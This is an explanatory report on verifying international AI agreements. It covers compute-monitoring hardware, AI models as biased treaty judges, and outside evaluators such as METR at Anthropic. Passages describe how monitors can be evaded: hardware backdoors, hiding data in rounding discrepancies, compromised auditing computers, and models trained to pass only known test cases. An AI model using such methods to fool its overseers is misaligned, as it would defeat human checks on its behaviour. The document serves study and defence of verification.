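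A registry doesn't show what the chips are doing. Traffic in and out of the building shows more, since a model that serves customers receives questions and sends back text. Inspectors would also have to monitor the computation or re-run parts of it to tell whether a training run followed the rules. Equipment that measures more could also leak more. Daley points out that a monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn which buildings do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training.

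### Instruments that both sides can open

Arms control researchers faced the same problem when they looked for ways to confirm that a container held a nuclear warhead. A detector good enough to identify a warhead by its radiation also records clues to the warhead's design. The researchers developed information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show inspectors only a yes or a no. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives two examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum. If the builders make a dozen identical copies of such a device, the inspector can choose one at random to use on the warhead and take others home to dismantle.

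This approach has failed for complicated electronics. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review's finding that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

The IAEA has a looser arrangement, in which many of its specialised instruments come from national support programmes. Member governments pay their own laboratories and companies to develop equipment for the agency. The United States has run a large programme since 1977. Canada and Sweden developed a camera that shows inspectors the faint glow of spent reactor fuel under water. The agency tests equipment before authorising it for inspections and has specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment.

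This works well enough for a camera pointed at a storage pond, because inspectors can still count the fuel themselves if someone has tampered with the camera. But inspectors can't tell what AI chips have computed by looking at them.

### Why a finished chip is so hard to check

Harack and colleagues call advanced semiconductors very difficult to verify and note that miniaturisation makes some kinds of checking harder. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors under many layers of wiring. To see them all, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. X-rays can image a small region without damage, but they are too slow for routine checks of whole chips, so nobody has fully examined the chips that go into a data centre.

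Running the chip can't rule out sabotage either. A saboteur could add a backdoor, a hidden flaw that activates only when the chip receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such numbers, so a tester who tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

Even destroying a chip to inspect it may not reveal sabotage. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, without adding parts or altering the layout. Another team later found a way to see such changes under a microscope, but only after stripping the chip down.

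Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available defences from design to factory and found that none gives enough protection on its own. They recommend combining several layers, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and using neutral authorities to help verify manufacturing. Such an authority would be a monitoring body, so governments could try to capture it in the same ways as any other.

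### Adopt a design, share one or duplicate it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from doing certain things. Rival states would first have to agree on a design, and Aarne and Petrie compare three ways to reach that agreement.

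The quickest way to get verification equipment is to adopt an existing security chip. Commercial designs are often too weak, because their makers are in a hurry and don't expect attacks from governments. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan are better, since experts from any country can review them. Their review works well against careless mistakes but less well against a flaw planted deliberately by someone who knows more than the reviewers.

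Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The case is much stronger for Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates random numbers. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. The standard was public, but the American standards agency did not withdraw it until 2014.

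Rivals could instead design a new chip together and make each other justify every choice. Engineers would then have had to explain those constants before anyone adopted them. The method fails if one side knows of an attack that the other hasn't discovered, because its engineers can give an innocent reason for a choice that leaves the chip open to that attack. The method is also slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the lead time for new chips at two to five years, including the time needed to replace enough of the old ones, compared with one to three years for adding secure processors and enclosures to existing hardware.

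If the rivals can't work together, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could not produce a false report by itself, and a country outside both blocs could trust the device if it didn't expect the blocs to collude. The weak point is the part that compares the outputs, since both blocs have to trust it and its enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think duplication might be affordable if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

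Duplicate processors are better at preventing falsified results than at preventing obstruction. Either bloc could lock the other's chips by making its own processor disagree, much as any one member of Khrushchev's troika could have stopped an inspection. A mistake in the shared specification would also appear in both processors, so they would agree on a wrong answer.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to break. They reject this arrangement for the processors because the maker could plant a flaw that let it restrict its rival's computing. They expect a mix of approaches to work best. Existing designs may be good enough for software and processor logic, which engineers can check fairly rigorously after the fact, but the enclosure probably needs a joint design.

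### Testing one chip in a thousand

Even if a design is sound, a factory could add something to it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc watch production and that chips go to randomly chosen testing centres. Each customer would receive a random assortment of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch. Testers would also try to break into perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices and image some of the chips in detail.

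Suppose a saboteur slips n altered devices into the output and testers pick each device with probability p. Each altered device escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers pick at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this expression as the chance of picking none, but it uses the resulting figure of 63% correctly.

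| Altered devices | Chance of picking at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling is thus a reasonable defence against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because it would need many altered devices, but a poor defence against theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Testers would have to take about 3% of the output to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 altered devices. In a production run of a million, that is about 30,000 devices instead of 1,000. The most thorough tests also destroy the chip.

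The table also assumes that testers recognise every altered chip they test. If they miss half of them, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%.

### Rivals who share no electronics

In a 2026 proposal, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommends that rivals largely give up on building chips they can both trust. Each side would rely on its own computers, and both would have to inspect only simple physical parts. The most important of these is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form consists of glass fibres fused together so that light entering by one fibre leaves by two. It has no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

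*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes equipment that would sit between the AI servers and the outside world. The inspector's processor reads the traffic and computes a hash of each batch, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Only the hashes go to the inspector's headquarters.

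A splitter gives the owner a copy of the outgoing signal, and the owner recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The owner also retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the inspector's processor confirm that the owner hasn't changed the hashes on the way.

Ordinary network traffic contains some random numbers, in which the owner could hide messages. The equipment would replace these numbers with ones that neither side controls. To generate each replacement, both sides commit to a random number before seeing the other's, then reveal their numbers, and the equipment combines the two.

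The owner keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a sealed room in the data centre. If the data are missing or produce a different hash, the owner fails the check. Cankaya wants at least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They re-run the computation, compare the result with what left the building and check whether the agreement allowed the work. A verdict comes out only if all the sets of computers agree, and both sides see it.

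Re-running AI work takes fast chips, which may have backdoors of their own. Cankaya would therefore keep the owner's claimed answer away from these chips so that a rigged one couldn't copy it. A small trusted computer would send them the inputs, collect their result and compare it with the claimed answer.

The largest remaining leak is in the text that the AI produces. Rounding differences between chips can make a re-run differ slightly from the original, so the check has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an owner can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could smuggle out

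200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya argues that exact re-runs are possible if the owner records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. If exact re-runs work at full scale, they would prevent most of the leak.

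The scheme also depends on guards and sensors to stop the owner from sending data out by other routes, such as radio or power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others, and they had not tested their design in hardware when they published it. The two sides would also have to agree on how to handle errors, since a failed check might mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The inspector's computer could also leak secrets one bit at a time through deliberate mismatches, so Cankaya and colleagues propose limiting how many such faults the owner should tolerate.

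### What a clean audit proves

Random checks can limit cheating even if they cover very little of the work. Suppose a fraction p of the recorded computations breaks the rules, and the inspector checks n of them at random. If every check recognises a violation when there is one, the chance that all n come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

The inspector can find the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all n checks are clean, the inspector can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of the computations broke the rules.

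If 300 checks find no violations, the share of work that could be breaking the rules is limited to about 1%, and 10,000 such checks lower the limit to about 0.03%, whatever the size of the data centre. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, 0.03% of the work equals the full-time output of 60 chips, which is far too little to train a leading model but could be enough to run a banned one for a small team.

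The limit no longer holds if the owner has compromised the computer that does the checking. If the computer detects only a fraction q of the violations it examines, the chance of n clean checks becomes (1 − pq)^n, and the limit rises to about 3/(nq). If q is one half, the limit doubles. If the computer passes everything, q is zero and there is no limit, because the inspector would see 10,000 clean checks even if every computation broke the rules.

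An inspector who suspects that the owner has compromised the auditing computer faces the same arithmetic as an observer who suspects that a monitoring body is captured. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of compromise at 5%. With an uncompromised computer, an owner who breaks the rules in 1% of computations would pass 300 checks about 5% of the time. Allowing for the possible compromise, the chance of passing is nearly 10%. With 10,000 checks, an uncompromised computer would almost certainly catch this owner, but the overall chance of passing is still 5% because a compromised computer would always pass the owner. A clean audit can therefore never multiply the odds of compliance by more than 20, no matter how many checks the inspector runs.

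Unlike extra checks, a second computer can raise the ceiling. To get a false clearance in Cankaya's scheme, the owner has to compromise the third party's computer as well as the inspector's. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised and the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%, and the ceiling rises from 20 to 400. But if the two computers run the same code, one flaw might compromise both, and the ceiling could stay near 20. Cankaya therefore wants them to come from separate suppliers and share as little software as possible.

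None of this equipment covers work that was never recorded. A hidden data centre has no splitters, so finding the site depends on chip registries and intelligence agencies.

### Daley's demand for filterability

Hashes also serve Daley's principle of filterability, which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else. UNSCOM had no such filter for its recordings in Iraq. In the optical scheme, the owner can see exactly what leaves the building, but the inspector's processors still read everything inside it, so the filter depends on the seal around them. The hashes might also show a rival when a laboratory was working hardest, if busier chips produced more of them.

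Daley wants the monitoring body to state in advance what its equipment could reveal, and to test what a rival could infer from repeated queries combined with other sources. He also wants limits on how long the body keeps data. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks.

He also expects better analysis to make the problem worse. AI that helps an inspector find violations in limited data also helps a spy find secrets in it. An owner who fears what a rival could infer will hand over less data, which leaves the inspector less certain. The inspector then asks for more access, which confirms the owner's fears. A technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

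Zero-knowledge proofs might break this circle. This cryptographic method lets an owner prove that a computation was done as claimed without revealing the private data, so the inspector would not need a computer in the data centre that reads it. Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback because they are still slow. In one experiment, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 checks would take one chip almost three days, which is practical. But proofs work with whole numbers and AI chips round off fractions, and no one has yet found a way to make a proof match the original computation exactly.

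### Who is building it now

Small companies have started on parts of the equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is making a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and re-runs some of the chips' work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

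Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to make checkable first. One candidate is the claim that a cluster is only running models, not training them. AI companies know their own machines best, but they would also be inspected, and their advice could leave the equipment weakest where they have the most to hide. Donors to the IAEA have a similar influence when they choose which instruments to pay for.

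Waiting for a treaty before building anything would be a mistake, given the lead times. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from nuclear agreements that governments should start with an incomplete system, whose gaps they can close quickly once they have the political will. But if one country builds the early system, its rivals would be adopting another country's existing design.

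So far the work has been spread unevenly across countries. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported that the participants in a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people found essentially no community of researchers in mainland China working on verifying AI treaties.

On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss verification methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how to advance research on verification that both the United States and China can trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements will take more testing, involving public authorities and industry.

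Joint testing will be harder to arrange than a joint paper. Chinese and American engineers would have to attack each other's devices, and both governments would have to let them report what they found. Reporting a weakness in a rival's device also reveals that the engineer's own country knows how to exploit it.

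## Who trains an AI that judges evidence

Even if rivals trust the measuring equipment, someone still has to judge what it records. An AI could read a laboratory's secret files, answer one yes-or-no question about them, and then erase what it had read. The laboratory would reveal much less than it would to a human inspector. But whoever trained the AI or wrote the question would have a good deal of control over the answer.

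### A judge that keeps nothing

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as a go-between for parties that do not trust each other. The parties first agree on the model, the exact wording of the question, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, but the company does not want to show anyone its code. The model reads the code and can output only "YES" or "NO". If the output is "YES", both sides learn the result.

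The scheme needs a model that retains nothing between cases and a sealed system that lets data out only through the agreed answer. Both sides must also be able to confirm that the agreed model and question are in use. A one-word answer reveals at most one bit, but the parties would have to limit the number of questions.

The model must also be good enough for the task. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of small graphs were valid, it was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that the main obstacle is now trustworthiness rather than ability. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model and found no backdoors, but a rival government would doubt that.

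Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype with three small models running inside secure hardware. The hardware alone did not prevent leaks. In one test, hostile questions made models without further safeguards repeat protected details in 57% to 100% of their answers. Extra training and a second model that checked each answer before release cut the figure to about 1%. All users still have to trust the company that made the chips.

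A human inspector remembers what she has seen, and her government may ask her about it, as some governments asked the people they had lent to UNSCOM. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that programmers can write code that stores and transmits only what the job requires, and that all sides can inspect every byte of it. This advantage applies to the program that runs the model, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers, and inspecting them does not tell anyone how it will judge a case.

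Arms control has usually relied on evidence that is easier to check than an AI system's behavior. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that trained experts can independently validate such measurements, but that no comparable method yet exists for showing in advance what an AI system will do.

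Parts of the scheme already work between organisations on good terms. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on each other's private data. He thinks existing secure hardware is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

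A more ambitious proposal would build the judge into the systems the treaty restricts. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If rivals could verify that they all used such agents, they would need less intrusive monitoring. But an agent's refusals depend on how it interprets the treaty, so its trainer would in effect be interpreting the treaty for everyone. *Treaty-Following AI* considers constraining that interpretation with either the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties or special rules and an arbitration body for each treaty.

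In nuclear safeguards today, the IAEA's software only sorts open sources for its analysts, and people still write the findings.

### Where a government could take control

The wording of the question corresponds to a monitoring body's mandate. A model that must report any training run "for a military purpose" will flag different laboratories from one that must report any run an army paid for. The results also depend heavily on who writes the standard. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. An answer failed if it contained a phrase such as "One China principle" or did not acknowledge Taiwan's self-government. An official in Beijing would have marked the same answers very differently. The keyword rule would also fail an answer that merely reported Beijing's position.

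An AI's training data are comparable to the education of a monitoring body's staff. Language models learn mostly from text on the web, and governments write some of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state media and found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Developers can also filter this material out, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how this was done to reduce state propaganda in a European model's Russian-language data. The developers had a good reason, since Russian law punishes people who publish views opposed to the state's on some topics. A Russian diplomat would still object that Westerners had selected which Russian opinions the model learned from.

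In post-training, after a model has learned from the web, its developer adjusts it using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its own answers. The people who write the raters' instructions influence the model's answers, much as supervisors influence inspectors' reports by deciding which ones earn promotion. A government can use the law to influence those who write the instructions. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

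Choosing a base model, the starting point for further training, is like choosing which country's laboratories will lend the staff. Most governments could not train a leading model themselves and would have to adopt one from a rival or an ally, along with its undocumented tendencies. A model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public is easier to vet, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that a cheat can also practise on it in private until he finds evidence that fools it.

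The file that the model reads is like the intelligence that governments give inspectors. An AI that retains nothing between cases has no record that the same source sent a forgery last year, whereas human analysts at the IAEA can compare a new document with twenty years of earlier ones. Giving the model a library to search would help, but whoever controlled the library could then influence the model's judgments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that models' answers differed more between languages when the models searched state media aimed at foreigners.

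Updating an AI judge after the parties adopt it is like replacing a monitoring body's staff. The United States needed a vote of the OPCW's members to remove José Bustani as director-general, whereas a developer could change an AI judge overnight with a software update. To prevent this, the parties could freeze the model and require joint approval for any replacement. But a frozen model becomes outdated, and cheats have longer to learn its weaknesses.

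### How judgments vary with country and language

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models whether they agreed with statements about seven disputes between the United States and China. Each statement also appeared in reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. The researchers scored 19,712 answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12, and every Chinese model scored below every American one. The gap was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and close to zero on the role of the dollar. Because the study included only one model from each developer, it cannot separate the effect of nationality from other differences between companies.

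The language of the question mattered about as much. All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average, while switching to Portuguese moved them only 0.12 points. Ko found the opposite for some Chinese models. DeepSeek Chat, for example, passed five of the ten questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko's test is much smaller, though, and its scores don't fit its main result. It reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but at least two of those 15 scored the same in both languages.

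A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably predict which country an individual model will favour. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered four East Asian disputes and found that a Korean model consistently supported Korea, even in other languages, but a Japanese model showed no clear bias towards Japan.

These tests mostly ask for opinions. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) came closer to the work of a treaty judge. They wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations, and gave each scenario to seven models twice, with the countries' roles swapped. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity or argue for one side. Another AI then scored 5,600 pairs of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally they treated the two countries. For countries in conflict or tension, the models averaged between 2.9 and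 5.0. Every model scored 0.5 to 2.1 points lower for fictional countries and peaceful neighbours.

Much of that unevenness had nothing to do with countries. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a prompt, the answers differed by 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 when they swapped the countries in the same scenarios. In an AI judge, this inconsistency may be as serious as national bias, because a government could dispute any verdict that might have changed with a different opening line.

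In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven models before and after post-training to find out where the bias comes from. They asked the models which of two countries had acted more justifiably, using 79 scenarios and 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China. Afterwards, in English, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region.

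A result of six out of seven could easily be luck, and the test may miss preferences in models that have not yet learned to answer questions properly. But if the result holds, whoever controls post-training has more influence over an AI judge than whoever fills the web with propaganda. The models in all these studies are also weaker than today's best, which may be more even-handed.

### Whether instructions or retraining remove the bias

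Telling a model to be fair does not reliably make it fair. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models two national accounts of each of 109 historical events and asked which was correct. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time, and 83% of the time when told to be unbiased. The Russian model GigaChat-Max also preferred the American account, and the instruction barely changed that either.

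When instructed to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. Anyone who can add a sentence to the judge's instructions can impose a bias far more easily than an honest operator can remove one. Only 14 of the events involved the two countries, so the percentages are rough, but the asymmetry is too large to be an accident of the sample.

Bladon and Bent had more success with Qwen. An instruction to be neutral cut its odds in favour of China from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When they asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, the odds were still about 7 to 1. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, Qwen's final choices were almost even, but those of Google's Gemma went more strongly against China.

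Abboud and colleagues identified one cause and partly fixed it. Some models dismissed a scenario as untrue when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the roles were reversed. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Instructing the models to treat the stated facts as true made three of them more even-handed. Inspectors could not use this fix on real evidence, because a model that must accept the evidence it is given cannot detect a forgery.

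None of these studies retrained a model to remove its national bias. Post-training seems to have created much of the preference in Qwen 2.5, so more post-training could probably reduce it. But the trainers would need an agreed neutral answer to train the model toward, and rivals who could agree on one for every dispute would have little need for an AI judge.

### Checks on the trainer

A rival government also has to worry that the trainer has sabotaged the model. Theorists have shown that a trainer can hide a flaw that ordinary testing will not find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore advises against relying on current tests of a model's behaviour. It calls for evidence that the developer used a particular training process and that the deployed model is the one that process produced.

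Rivals could provide that evidence by training the judge together. They would agree on the data, the code, the raters' instructions and the order of the steps. This would work best for the parts that people can read in full, such as the raters' instructions. Nobody can read all the text used to train a large model, so one side could still add something that the other doesn't notice.

Each side could then repeat the training on its own computers and compare the results. A mismatch could mean that the trainer departed from the recipe, but honest runs can also differ because small rounding differences between chips grow over a long run. To rule this out, the two sides would have to make every detail of the calculation identical or compare only short stretches of it. Even a match would not show that the recipe itself was trustworthy, and repeating the whole run would double the cost.

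Secret control cases are cheaper. They work like the samples of known content that the OPCW uses to test its laboratories. The parties could carry out a forbidden training run on purpose, under joint supervision, and mix its records in with the real files. Nobody could then dispute the correct answer. They could also submit the same file twice with the countries swapped. A model that treated one side differently in 22.3% of such pairs, as Qwen3.5-122B did, would escape detection in 12 pairs with probability

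(1 − 0.223)^12 ≈ 0.05

Twelve swapped pairs would therefore catch it 95% of the time. Harack explains that the cases must stay secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass only those cases. Control cases are still ordinary testing, so they can reveal bias and carelessness but can't rule out a hidden flaw.

A second model from a rival country gives some protection against hidden flaws, for the same reason that a second auditing computer does. There is also evidence that rival models can agree when the question is narrow enough. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the most pro-American of their 11 models, to sort 1,505 free-text answers by the position they took, and a Chinese model sorted them the same way 97.9% of the time. Abboud and colleagues gave a vaguer task to two judges, one American and one Chinese. The judges ranked the seven models almost identically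 but often scored individual cases differently, and a treaty judge has to get individual cases right.

### Two rival models and a hundred files

Suppose the United States and China ban large training runs "for military purposes" and have an American model and a Chinese model judge the same 100 files, 50 from each country's laboratories.

| Verdicts | American laboratories' files | Chinese laboratories' files |
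| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models find compliance | 41 | 40 |
| Both models find a violation | 2 | 3 |
| Only the American model finds a violation | 1 | 6 |
| Only the Chinese model finds a violation | 6 | 1 |

The models agree on 86 files and split on 14. In 12 of the 14 splits, the model that found a violation was judging a laboratory in the rival country. If accusations of either kind were equally likely, a pattern at least this lopsided would occur with probability

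(91 + 14 + 1)/2^14 ≈ 0.6%

At least one of the models is therefore probably biased, but the table doesn't show which. The American model might be right about all six Chinese laboratories that only it accused.

Before anyone opens the files, the two governments need a rule for cases where their models disagree. Requiring both models to agree would produce five findings of violation, but each government could block any finding by controlling its own model. If one model is enough, the number rises to 19, and each government can accuse whomever it likes. It would be sensible to send the disagreements to a panel of people from both countries and a third one. The panel would read 14 files instead of 100, although those 14 might well be the most sensitive.

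The panel would have to work out why the models' answers differed. In five of the files, perhaps, they differed on whether the records were complete, which engineers can check against the measuring equipment. In the other nine, a laboratory trained a model to plan deliveries and an army later bought it. The facts there are clear, but the answers differ on what "for military purposes" means. More training or a third model would only add another interpretation, so the governments that wrote the rule would have to decide whether it covers such a sale.

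Two models that learned from much of the same web text can make the same mistake. People should therefore also check the five agreed violations before anyone imposes a penalty, and they should check a random sample of the 81 clearances.

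## Who audits AI developers, and who audits the auditors

No treaty inspectors check AI developers yet. The nearest equivalents are evaluators, outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety claims. They usually work at the developer's invitation, and the developer decides what they see, may remove parts of their reports, sometimes pays them, and can end the arrangement. Some governments also test models themselves, and their testers depend less on the companies but more on politicians.

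### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to see little besides the models. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an embedded evaluator works inside the company with access much like an employee's, and can watch a model in training, follow decisions about its release and question staff.

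In October 2026 Anthropic gave access to its internal AI tools to six employees of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

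A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and, again, METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

METR's broad access at Anthropic lets it follow up problems that neither organization expected. An assessor at OpenAI may have to stop where its agreed scope ends, so readers of a report that found no problems also need to know what the scope left out. Delays matter because a warning about a model is much less useful once customers are using it.

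Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is the comparison's main weakness, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has already criticized Anthropic in public. On 20 October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) posed little risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that weren't public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked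 from outside.

Two more METR reports followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been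 more informative than "less than two". This correction depended on figures in the private report, so readers of the public statement could not have made it.

These disagreements are good evidence that Anthropic does not dictate METR's conclusions. They don't rule out a milder bias, since METR agreed with Anthropic each time on the most important question, whether the risk was low. When evaluators have friends at a company, their criticism of it is more convincing than their reassurances to the public.

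Readers also can't check much of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be most useful there.

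A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

METR's evaluators had less access for an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. They saw chiefly five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions. That review contained no specific redactions at Anthropic's request. Deeper access gave METR better evidence for the later review, but METR could share a smaller part of it.

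Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since its rivals would read the report, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. Parliament could ask for a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, to read the full evidence in confidence and say whether the conclusions follow from it. The OPCW does something similar when it splits a sample between two laboratories.

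### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising stronger internal controls and outside audits. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

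| Deadline | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company chooses its own auditor. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, a month before its minimum standards were due. An auditor hired that early may help write the standards and then have to judge its own advice.

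Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, noting that the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

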